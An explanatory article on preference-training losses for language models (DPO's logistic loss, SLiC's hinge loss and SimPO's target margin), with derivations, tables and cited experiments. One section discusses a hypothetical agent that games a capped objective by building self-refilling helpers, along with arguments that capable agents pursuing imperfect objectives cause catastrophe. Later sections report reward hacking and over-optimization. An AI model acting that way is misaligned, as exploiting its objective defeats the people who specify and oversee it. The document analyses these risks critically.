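# Preference losses with a margin threshold: the hinge loss, SLiC and SimPO

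## Preference pairs, margins and the logistic loss

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training. Developers take a prompt with two responses, one of which a human or another model has judged better, and train the model to favour that response by reducing a number called the loss. For each pair, most of these losses depend on one quantity, the margin, which is the model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other. They differ once the margin is wide. The usual logistic loss keeps falling however wide the margin gets. Two other methods, SLiC and SimPO, add a threshold. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which reaches zero at a set margin and stays there, while SimPO subtracts a target margin from the actual one before applying the logistic loss.

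### The log-probability of a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the response has probability 0.1. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes too small to handle, so practitioners add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30, which is the logarithm of 0.1. This sum is the response's log-probability, measured in nats.

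A token's log-probability is never above zero, so long responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities than short ones. For this reason, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) divide the total by the number of tokens in *SimPO*, which would give −0.77 nats per token here.

Before preference training, a model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and raise the log-probability the model gives each answer, token by token. This data contains no examples of what to avoid. A preference pair adds one by combining a prompt with a chosen response and a rejected one. Either human raters or a model can judge the responses. In half of their set-ups, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with a separate ranking model, and took the top one as chosen and the bottom one as rejected.

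Most methods also keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model, and measure changes against it. The standard measure of how far the whole model has moved is the KL divergence. For one prompt x, with π for the trained model and π_ref for the reference, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses y drawn from π.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the trained model from the reference is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. It is zero only if the two models agree exactly. However, it increases with changes that aren't useful as well as those that are. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that some changes raise KL divergence without affecting quality,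 while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and raise it only slightly. They advise against using it to compare the amount of optimization across different training methods.

### From judgments to DPO

Raters disagree, so a model of preference has to use probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each response a single number, its reward r, and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B to σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2.

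The model is more restrictive than it looks, because leads add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and the model must give A an 88% chance of beating C, whatever the raters do. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences can violate this even when they rank all the responses consistently. A larger language model does not fix this mismatch.

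The older way to use such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then train the language model to earn high reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method now known as DPO, removed the separate reward model. The step that makes this possible is a known formula for the best solution of the penalized problem:

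π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The constant is hopeless to compute, since it runs over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What is left is βm, with

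m = log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

This is the reference-relative margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response is σ(βm). DPO minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(βm), averaged over the pairs.

Suppose training moves the chosen response from −2.30 to −2.00 nats and the rejected one from −2.50 to −3.20. The scores are the changes, +0.30 and −0.70, so the margin is 1.00. Because the margin depends only on these changes and not on the starting values, it can be large even when the model still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. This is common. After DPO training, Meng and colleagues found that the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

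### The gradient weight

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, in steps proportional to the loss's gradient. To see how hard one pair pushes, write u = βm. The loss is −log σ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)), and its derivative with respect to u is

−e^(−u) / (1 + e^(−u)) = −1 / (1 + e^u) = −σ(−u).

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is

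−β · σ(−βm) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)].

The reference model is frozen, so it drops out of the bracket. The bracket gives a direction, up for the chosen response and down for the rejected one. The factor σ(−βm) is the gradient weight. It is also the probability that a rater prefers the rejected response, when the model is used to predict raters' choices. The weight is near 1 for a pair that the model gets badly wrong and smaller for a pair that it gets right.

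| Scaled margin βm | Predicted chance that a rater prefers the chosen response | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−βm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts in the top row because the model and its reference are identical when training begins. By the bottom row, the push has shrunk to about a seventy-fifth of its initial strength, but it is not zero, so increasing the margin would still lower the loss. The margin may already be very large at that point. With β = 0.1, a scaled margin of 5 means a margin of 50 nats, so training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by e^50, or roughly 5 × 10^21.

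Disagreement among raters can stop the margin from growing. If 80% of them prefer one response, the majority's labels push the margin up and the minority's push it down. The two pushes cancel at a scaled margin of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, where each majority label has a weight of 0.2 and each minority label a weight of 0.8. Wills and colleagues state the general rule that the best scaled margin is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when raters are unanimous.

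When a dataset holds only one or a few judgments of each pair, those judgments are often unanimous. A true preference of 80% may then appear in the data as 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimum of the DPO loss then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty from which DPO was derived no longer restrains the policy on that pair. They suggest that RLHF suffers less in practice because a fitted reward model never reaches the infinite rewards needed to fit unanimous data exactly. DPO lacks this protection, although developers can stop training early.

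### Why a push without an end is a worry

The chosen response is one example of what people want, and the margin is a proxy for quality. Beyond some point, a wider margin may no longer indicate better quality, but training continues to widen it.

Writers on AI safety described a general version of this concern before preference losses existed. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the Alignment Forum, argues that the highest-scoring solution to a loosely specified goal tends to be an extreme one that nobody had in mind. In its example, an agent has to fill a cauldron. If the score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the workshop floods. Capping the score at four buckets removes the reward for extra water, but the agent can still gain by making success more certain. It can raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that refill the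 cauldron over and over, which floods the workshop anyway.

The agent in that story is hypothetical and can plan, whereas gradient descent on a fixed list of pairs does not, so the story is at most a reason to check what remains uncapped when a score is capped. The same caution applies to the result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed and imperfect objective over outcomes brings about catastrophe, and that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results instead. It also acknowledges that most recorded cases of reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign.

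The problem usually takes a milder, measurable form called **over-optimization**, in which real quality falls while the training objective still improves. Gao and colleagues demonstrated it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against the proxies. As the language model's KL divergence from the starting model grew, the gold score first rose and later fell.

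*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses how far preference data can support moving a policy from its reference model. In its analysis, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two numbers, the KL divergence allowed and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much preference data therefore supports only about 2.3 nats of additional KL divergence. Going beyond the limit set by the data brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. This is a concern for the logistic loss, which keeps pushing the margin up however large it already is.

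Their experiments, like those of Gao and colleagues, use a separate reward model, which DPO does not have. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same problem without one. Quality rose and then fell in models trained directly on preference pairs, with both the hinge loss and the logistic loss.

### How experiments measure quality

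Much of the evidence on these losses comes from benchmarks in which one language model judges another's responses. AlpacaEval 2 gives 805 instructions to the tested model and to GPT-4 Turbo, which also judges which response is better. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response. The judge favours long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. Asking one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

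Arena-Hard compares a model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4 on 500 harder, mostly technical prompts. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports 98.6% agreement with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. Meng and colleagues report Arena-Hard win rates without correcting for length.

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with definite answers, is a check on whether preference training has damaged skills it was not meant to change. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports a significant drop on GSM8K after DPO training on dialogue data unrelated to mathematics.

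A threshold could address these problems directly, because a pair stops contributing to the gradient once its margin is wide enough. But it may only shift the pressure on the model elsewhere, since other pairs update the same parameters, a margin constrains only the difference between the two responses' scores, and the loss may contain other terms that have no threshold.

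## The hinge loss in SLiC

The hinge loss for a preference pair is max(0, δ − m), where m is the margin and the threshold δ is a positive number that developers choose before training. While the margin is below δ, each extra nat of margin lowers the loss by one. At δ the loss reaches zero and stays there as the margin grows. The gradient weight is therefore one for every pair below the threshold, however far below, and zero for every pair that has reached it.

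The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, a family of classifiers from the early 1990s. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains the link by treating a preference pair as a classification problem, in which the model is right if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. Gradient descent can't minimize the number of errors directly, because a small change in the margin usually leaves that number unchanged. The hinge and logistic losses both replace it with a function that decreases as a negative margin rises towards zero. Once every margin exceeds δ, the hinge loss is at its minimum, but the logistic loss can still fall.

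Consider a pair that the model initially ranks the wrong way round, with log-probabilities of −2.60 nats for the chosen response and −2.30 for the rejected one. The score here is the plain log-probability, and δ is 1. Suppose that each update raises the chosen response by 0.10 and lowers the rejected one by 0.30. (Real updates are less regular.)

| Updates so far | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Hinge loss | Hinge weight | Logistic weight at this margin (β = 1) |
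|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.60 | −2.30 | −0.30 | 1.30 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | −2.50 | −2.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | −2.40 | −2.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −2.30 | −3.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 4 | −2.20 | −3.50 | 1.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The fourth update is as large as the first, although the pair is only 0.10 short of the threshold by then, so the margin overshoots to 1.30. The hinge loss has zero gradient above the threshold, so it doesn't bring the margin back down. With the logistic loss, the updates would have shrunk as the margin grew, but they would still be increasing it in the last row.

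### Sequence Likelihood Calibration

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) introduced SLiC, short for Sequence Likelihood Calibration, in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. It was originally meant to fix a problem with summarization and similar tasks, not to learn from human preferences. Fine-tuning data usually contains a single good text for each input, so the model gets no direct information about which of two other plausible texts is better, and its probabilities can rank its own outputs badly. As a result, generating more candidates and picking the most probable one can make the output worse.

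The method adds a further stage of training after fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune a model on inputs with reference texts, and keep the checkpoint that best predicts held-out references.
2. Generate several candidates for each training input. Most of the experiments used 15, produced by beam search, a procedure that keeps the most probable partial texts at each step.
3. Score each candidate by its similarity to the reference text. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the two texts, over spans of one, two, four and eight tokens.
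4. Continue training on a calibration loss, which moves the candidates' probabilities into line with their similarity scores, plus a regularizer that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned behaviour.

No human judges anything in this process. The candidates all come from the fine-tuned model, and the method generates them only once.

The paper compared four calibration losses, three of which are hinge losses on the difference in log-probability between two candidates. The gains below are relative improvements over the fine-tuned model in ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference. They are averaged over four summarization datasets for a model of about 500 million parameters.

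| Calibration loss | Threshold | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The same for every pair | 4.27% |
| Margin | Proportional to the difference in similarity | 3.63% |
| List-wise rank | Proportional to the number of places between the two candidates in the ranking | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | None; it raises the average similarity, weighted by probability | 3.47% |

The rank loss, the simplest of the losses, did best. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than how similar each one is to the reference. But this is weak evidence for a constant threshold, because the losses differ by less than one percentage point. The margin loss also beat the rank loss on all three versions of ROUGE on one of the four datasets, RedditTIFU.

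They also tried two regularizers. One was a supervised term that raised the probability of the reference text, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the other penalized KL divergence from the fine-tuned model on the tokens of the reference text. The two performed almost identically, with gains of 4.06% and 4.09%. The hinge loss alone still gave a gain of 3.48%, about 85% of the improvement. The model may have remained stable without a regularizer partly because it had written both candidates in every pair itself.

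For the final runs, Zhao and colleagues used a model with two billion parameters, the rank loss and a threshold of 10 nats. At that threshold, the better candidate has to be about 22,000 times as probable as the worse one before the loss reaches zero. The resulting models matched or beat the best published results on eight tasks. Calibration also fixed the original problem of quality peaking and then falling as a model generates more candidates. In the paper's tests, the calibrated models' quality rose steadily with the number of candidates.

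### SLiC-HF: ranking by human preference

A year later, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) replaced similarity to a reference text with human preference. Their version, *SLiC-HF*, has the loss

max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ log π(y_ref).

The first term is the hinge loss on the plain log-probability margin, with δ = 1.0 in the experiments. The second is a supervised term weighted by λ, where y_ref is a good response to the same prompt, either written by a human or chosen as the best of the model's own candidates. The supervised term is meant to replace RLHF's KL penalty without requiring a second copy of the model in memory. It has no threshold, so it still contributes a gradient after the hinge loss reaches zero.

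SLiC can obtain its pairs in two ways. In the sample-and-rank variant, developers train a ranking model on human comparisons. The fine-tuned model then writes eight candidates for each prompt, and the ranking model compares them in a knockout tournament. Each of the seven matches yields one pair, with the winner as the chosen response. The direct variant uses the human comparisons as the pairs. This is about as simple as ordinary fine-tuning, but other models wrote the responses in those comparisons, so they may differ considerably from what the model in training would write.

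The experiments used Reddit posts with short summaries, a standard dataset at the time, and 64,000 human comparisons collected for an earlier RLHF project. The main model had 770 million parameters. The ranking model had 11 billion and matched the human choice in 73% of held-out comparisons. The experiments also used the ranking model to measure success, by comparing each model's summaries with the human-written ones.

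| Training | Average words | Win rate according to the ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written summaries | 27.1 | 50% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further fine-tuning on the chosen responses in the human comparisons | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight candidates | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | 38.0 | 86.21% |

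The two middle rows show the value of including rejected responses. Training only on good examples, even ones picked by the same ranking model, recovered about half of the improvement. But SLiC-HF's score in the bottom row is inflated, because the same model labelled its training pairs and scored the results.

In a more independent test, human raters compared four summaries of each of 100 posts. They picked the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73% of the time and the human-written one 13%. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues also compared their model with a 6-billion-parameter model from the earlier project, trained by reinforcement learning, and raters preferred SLiC-HF by 66% to 34%. However, the SLiC-HF summaries were longer, averaging 36.9 words against 33.0, and the two systems performed about equally when the researchers controlled for length. A variant that labelled its pairs with a pointwise reward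 model led by only 56% to 44%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The 2023 comparison did show that a simple loss on fixed pairs could perform about as well as reinforcement learning while using about a quarter of the memory for model weights during training. More recently, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports lower benchmark scores for SLiC than for DPO or SimPO.

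### Length growth in the direct variant

During training, the direct variant's calibration loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer. The 41-word average comes from a checkpoint that the researchers selected with the ranking model, before the summaries had grown too long. The sample-and-rank variant converged reliably. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues suggest that the responses from other models caused the direct variant's summaries to keep growing, although they did not test this.

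A hinge loss can improve in this way without controlling the model's output, because it depends only on the probabilities of the two responses in each pair, and the model's own summary is usually neither of them. Updates that separate the two responses can also make longer texts more probable in general, and the loss has no term that measures this. In sample-and-rank training, the pairs are the fine-tuned model's own summaries, so they are at least close to what it writes when training begins.

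However, this evidence does not isolate what happens after pairs pass the threshold. The average loss can fall before every pair has passed δ, and the supervised term was active throughout. The growth in length may have come from pairs still below the threshold. Sample-and-rank also lengthened the summaries, from 23.6 words to 38.0, before their length levelled off.

### The "hinge" option in current libraries

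Developers who select a hinge loss in a training library today usually get something different from SLiC-HF. The usual version comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), who set out in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* to build a counterpart of DPO that uses the hinge loss of support vector machines. They kept DPO's reference-relative margin and swapped the logistic loss for

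max(0, 1 − βm) = β · max(0, 1/β − m).

The right-hand side is an ordinary hinge loss with a threshold of 1/β. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO part of its TRL library, likewise describes beta as the reciprocal of the margin in the "hinge" setting. The hinge loss in the PyTorch library torchtune is credited to Liu and colleagues, and its code is based on TRL's. Torchtune's default scale of 0.1 gives a threshold of 10 nats, ten times the value in SLiC-HF.

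Changing the score also changes which pairs are active when training begins. SLiC-HF uses the plain margin, so a pair that the fine-tuned model already ranks correctly by more than δ has zero loss from the start. With a reference-relative margin, every pair starts at a margin of zero and is therefore active. At a scale of 0.1, a pair stays active until training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 22,000, whether or not the model ranked the pair correctly to begin with.

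Liu and colleagues also dropped the supervised term because it did not significantly improve their results. In TRL it is a separate loss that developers can add, and in another library, Twinkle, its weight is zero by default. Without it, a model whose pairs have all passed the threshold receives no gradient. In the original loss, the supervised term would still provide one, as the derivatives in *3D-Properties* (2024) show.

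The name "SLiC" is used for both the original loss and the reference-relative hinge. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses it for the reference-relative hinge, as do Tang and colleagues, who note that the original had a supervised part. A result reported for "SLiC" may therefore belong to either loss, and a reader has to check the formula.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the reference model matters by training 770-million-parameter models with both kinds of hinge loss. Neither loss had a supervised term, and both used a scale of 0.05, which puts the threshold at 20 nats. The figures below show how often each judge preferred the response of a model trained directly on human pairs to the target text from the fine-tuning data.

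| Loss | Reddit: proxy reward model | Reddit: gold reward model | Reddit: language model judge | Dialogue: language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, plain margin | 86.9% | 79.8% | 60.5% | 15.7% |
| Hinge, reference-relative margin | 83.9% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 22.9% |
| Logistic, reference-relative margin (DPO) | 84.4% | 76.1% | 67.7% | 24.0% |

On the Reddit summaries, the plain hinge loss did best according to both reward models and worst according to the language model judge. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. The gold reward model was meant to detect that, but it was trained on the same human comparisons as the proxy and may share its errors. On dialogue, the plain hinge loss did worst on every measure. Its disadvantage shrank with better-chosen training pairs. On Reddit, it then scored 69.3% against 70.8% according to the language model judge.

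The two losses with a reference model performed similarly throughout, and human raters did not clearly prefer either. In these experiments the choice of score mattered more than the choice between a hinge and a logistic loss. But the threshold of 20 nats is so high that many pairs may never have reached it, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of stopping at a threshold.

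### The reference model as a per-pair threshold

The reference model can also be seen as part of the threshold. Write p for the model's plain margin, log π(chosen) − log π(rejected), and a for the reference model's own plain margin on the same pair. The reference-relative margin is m = p − a, so the library hinge loss becomes

max(0, δ − (p − a)) = max(0, (δ + a) − p).

This is a hinge loss on the plain margin, with a threshold of δ + a. The threshold is high for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly by a wide margin, and low or even negative for pairs that it ranks incorrectly.

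The same rearrangement works for DPO, whose loss is log(1 + e^(β(a − p))). Yang and colleagues divide this loss by β and let β grow. The result tends to zero if p is greater than a, because the exponential vanishes, and to a − p if p is less than a, because the exponential becomes much larger than 1. In the limit, DPO therefore becomes the hinge loss max(0, a − p), with the reference model's margin as the threshold.

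In practice, DPO training is far from that limit. At β = 0.1, moving one nat past a lowers the rescaled DPO loss only from 6.93 to 6.44. The gradient weight is one half at a, and the gradient keeps pushing well beyond it.

Kyunghyun Cho explores the hinge version in a blog post, *Continued musing on DPO*. If the reference model prefers the rejected response, so that a is negative, the trained model can still prefer that response, as long as it does so no more strongly than the reference model. If the reference model ranks the pair correctly, the trained model has to prefer the chosen response at least as strongly as the reference model does.

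Cho points out that this hinge loss is already zero when training begins, since p then equals a for every pair, so there is almost nothing to learn. Ordinary DPO avoids this problem because its loss starts at 0.69, with a gradient weight of one half, not close to zero as Cho suggests. The library hinge loss also avoids it, by setting its threshold 1/β above the reference model's margin.

Cho also allows the reference model's margin, a, to be multiplied by a factor k, so that the threshold becomes k·a. If k is 2, a pair with a = 3 has a threshold of 6, and the model must double its existing margin to reach it. A pair with a = −3 has a threshold of −6, which it passes before training begins. The model then learns only from pairs it already ranks correctly, which Cho calls a weird way to keep a model close to its reference. If k is zero, the reference model no longer affects the loss, and the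 model learns only from pairs it ranks wrongly.

### Satisfied pairs that the model still ranks wrongly

Yang and colleagues study the pairs for which p has risen above a but is still below zero. The loss on these pairs has fallen, but the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose a pair has a = −20, the scale is 0.1, and training raises p to −5. The reference-relative margin is now 15 nats. DPO's loss on the pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20, and its predicted chance that a rater prefers the chosen response is 82%, but the model still makes the rejected response about 150 times as likely as the chosen one.

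DPO would continue to push on this pair, with a weight of 0.18. The library hinge loss stopped contributing when p reached its threshold, δ + a = 10 − 20 = −10. The rejected response was still 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one at that point, so a fixed stopping point leaves pairs like this one in the wrong order.

Such pairs appear to be common. Yang and colleagues measured the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on a standard preference dataset. They estimated that even the ideal RLHF solution would favour the rejected response in 45.5% of the pairs. That solution's plain margin is the reference margin a plus the difference in reward divided by β. The reward term averaged only 0.20 nats, while a had a standard deviation of 47 nats, so the reference model's initial ranking almost always decided which response the solution favoured.

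The rewards are probably on the wrong scale for this formula. At β = 0.1, an average of 0.20 nats implies a difference in reward of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would then split 50.5% to 49.5%, which is unlikely for pairs built from the best and worst of several responses. If so, the 45.5% is roughly the share of pairs in which the chosen response initially had the lower total log-probability. In some of those pairs, the total may be lower just because the chosen response is longer.

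Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can get stuck in this region because its gradient weight shrinks as p approaches zero. The severity depends on the pair. If a is −20, the weight at p = 0 is still 0.12, about a quarter of its starting value. If a is −47, one standard deviation below zero, the weight is 0.009, and the model would probably need many more updates to correct the ranking.

To test the effect directly, they weakened the reference model by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran preference training on the rest. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Their method, CPO, which subtracts an extra margin for each pair inside the logistic loss, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. During training, pairs first entered the region between a and zero under both methods, but many more stayed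 there under DPO.

Removing the negative thresholds alone did not match this result. When Yang and colleagues started from the ordinary model and replaced every negative a with zero, the length-controlled win rate was 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO. The extra margin evidently also helped in another way, possibly by keeping the gradient large on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

A more drastic remedy is to remove the reference model from the threshold and use the same positive threshold for every pair. SLiC-HF had done this with its plain margin and δ = 1.0. Cho notes that SimPO also does this, within a logistic loss.

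## SimPO's target margin and length normalization

Unlike SLiC-HF, SimPO puts its fixed target inside a logistic loss and measures the margin per token. Meng and colleagues designed it in 2024 to bring training closer to generation. DPO scores responses relative to a reference model, which is not used during generation. SimPO drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, which beam search also uses to rank candidates. The match with generation is still loose, because the SimPO models sampled their AlpacaEval 2 answers one token at a time, as chat models usually do, and sampling doesn't rank whole responses.

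### The loss and its gradient

Write |y| for the number of tokens in a response y. The margin is

m = log π(chosen)/|chosen| − log π(rejected)/|rejected|,

in nats per token, and the loss is

−log σ(βm − γ).

When the target margin γ is 0, SimPO's loss is DPO's logistic loss with a different score. Meng and colleagues borrowed the idea of a target margin from classifiers, where a wider margin between two classes often improves performance on new data. Statisticians who use the Bradley-Terry model call the same constant a home advantage.

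SimPO's target margin γ always gives the rejected response a home advantage. With γ = 1.6, a chosen response whose score equals the rejected one's has a predicted 17% chance of winning. If the labels were swapped, the other response would also have a predicted 17% chance. The two chances do not add up to 100%, so the formula no longer describes how raters choose. The constant γ is better understood as a way to keep the loss high until the chosen response's score leads by a wider margin.

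The same steps as for DPO give the gradient:

−β · σ(γ − βm) · [∇ log π(chosen)/|chosen| − ∇ log π(rejected)/|rejected|].

The gradient weight is σ(γ − βm). The table compares the weight with no target to the weight at γ = 1.6, the value Meng and colleagues used for one of their models.

| Scaled margin βm | Loss, γ = 1.6 | Gradient weight, γ = 1.6 | Gradient weight, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
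| 1.6 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3.2 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

### The push beyond the target

The pair in the second row has just reached its target, and its weight is still 0.50, the same weight DPO gives every pair at the start of training. Beyond the target the weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so a wider margin always lowers the loss. The target shifts the logistic curve to the right by γ without changing its shape.

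A larger γ therefore increases the weight on every pair, whatever its margin. The increase is small for pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, because their weight is already close to 1. At a scaled margin of −3, raising γ from 0 to 1.6 changes the weight only from 0.95 to 0.99. At a scaled margin of 5, the same change makes the weight almost five times as large, and for still wider margins the ratio approaches e^1.6 ≈ 4.95. In relative terms, γ adds most to the pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which would have zero gradient under a hinge loss.

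SimPO's loss keeps pushing the margin up after it reaches the target, though descriptions of SimPO often suggest otherwise. Meng and colleagues themselves write that γ ensures a difference of at least γ between the two scaled scores. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) says the push persists until the margin reaches γ/β, which a reader could easily take to mean that it ends there. A hinge loss with the same target, such as RePO's, does stop at that point. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) derives SimPO's gradient weight and correctly gives its value at the target as 0.5.

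The common reading has some use as a rough guide. Well past the target, each further unit of scaled margin divides the weight by about e, so the push to widen the margin fades, and training runs are short. But γ does not fix the final margin, which also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the other pairs.

### Nats per token

Because γ applies to the scaled margin, the target in nats per token is γ/β. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) omits this division and gives the target for the average log-probability as γ, which is twice the correct value at β = 2 and ten times the correct value at β = 10.

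The table converts the settings Meng and colleagues chose for their models. "Base" means they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves before preference training, and "Instruct" means they started from a finished chat model. The last row gives the defaults from the documentation of PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.SimPOLoss*, a widely available implementation.

| Setting | β | γ | Target, nats per token | Target for two 200-token responses, nats |
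|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 160 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 24 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 112 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better-labelled pairs | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 60 |
| torchtune defaults | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50 |

Comparing values of γ alone can be misleading. The fifth row has the largest γ in the table but a lower target per token than three other rows.

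All of these targets are far above the threshold in SLiC-HF, where Zhao, Joshi and colleagues set δ to 1 nat for the whole response. A margin of 1 nat makes the chosen response 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. For two 200-token responses, the Mistral-Base target makes it about 10^69 times as probable. Part of the difference comes from length, since SLiC-HF's summaries ran to about 40 words. But even for two 50-token summaries, the Mistral-Base target would be 40 nats, forty times SLiC-HF's threshold.

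A high per-token target also limits how the model can reach it. An average log-probability cannot rise above zero, so a margin of 0.8 requires the rejected response to average −0.8 or lower. Suppose both responses start at −0.5 nats per token. Even if the model became certain of every token in the chosen response, the margin would be only 0.5, so the pair can reach its target only if the rejected response becomes less probable.

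### Why SimPO divides by length

Suppose a prompt has two responses. The first has 300 tokens and averages −0.6 nats per token, for a total of −180. The second has 100 tokens and averages −0.8, for a total of −80. The longer response has the higher average but a much lower total. The next table compares the case where raters choose the longer response with the case where they choose the shorter one. Both weights use γ = 1.6, with β = 0.1 for the totals and β = 2 for the averages.

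| Chosen response | Margin in total log-probability | Gradient weight | Margin per token | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 300-token one | −100 | above 0.999 | +0.2 | 0.77 |
| The 100-token one | +100 | below 0.001 | −0.2 | 0.88 |

When the loss uses total log-probabilities, its gradient is largest for pairs whose chosen response is longer, so the model learns to make long texts more probable. If the chosen response is shorter, the pair seems to have passed its target already, and the model learns almost nothing from it. With average log-probabilities per token, both kinds of pair contribute, and the pair that the model ranks wrongly per token contributes slightly more.

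Meng and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained SimPO without dividing by length. In pairs whose chosen response was shorter, the trained model still gave that response the lower average log-probability. With the division, the average margin was positive whatever the difference in length.

Dividing by length also changes each token's weight in the gradient. In DPO, every token in a pair has the same weight, so a 300-token response contributes three times as many terms to the gradient as a 100-token one, and long responses can dominate training. SimPO gives both responses in a pair the same total weight and divides it evenly among each response's tokens. In the first row of the table, the loss raises the log-probability of each token in the 300-token chosen response with a weight of 2 × 0.77/300 ≈ 0.005, and lowers that of each token in the 100-token rejected response with a weight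 three times as large.

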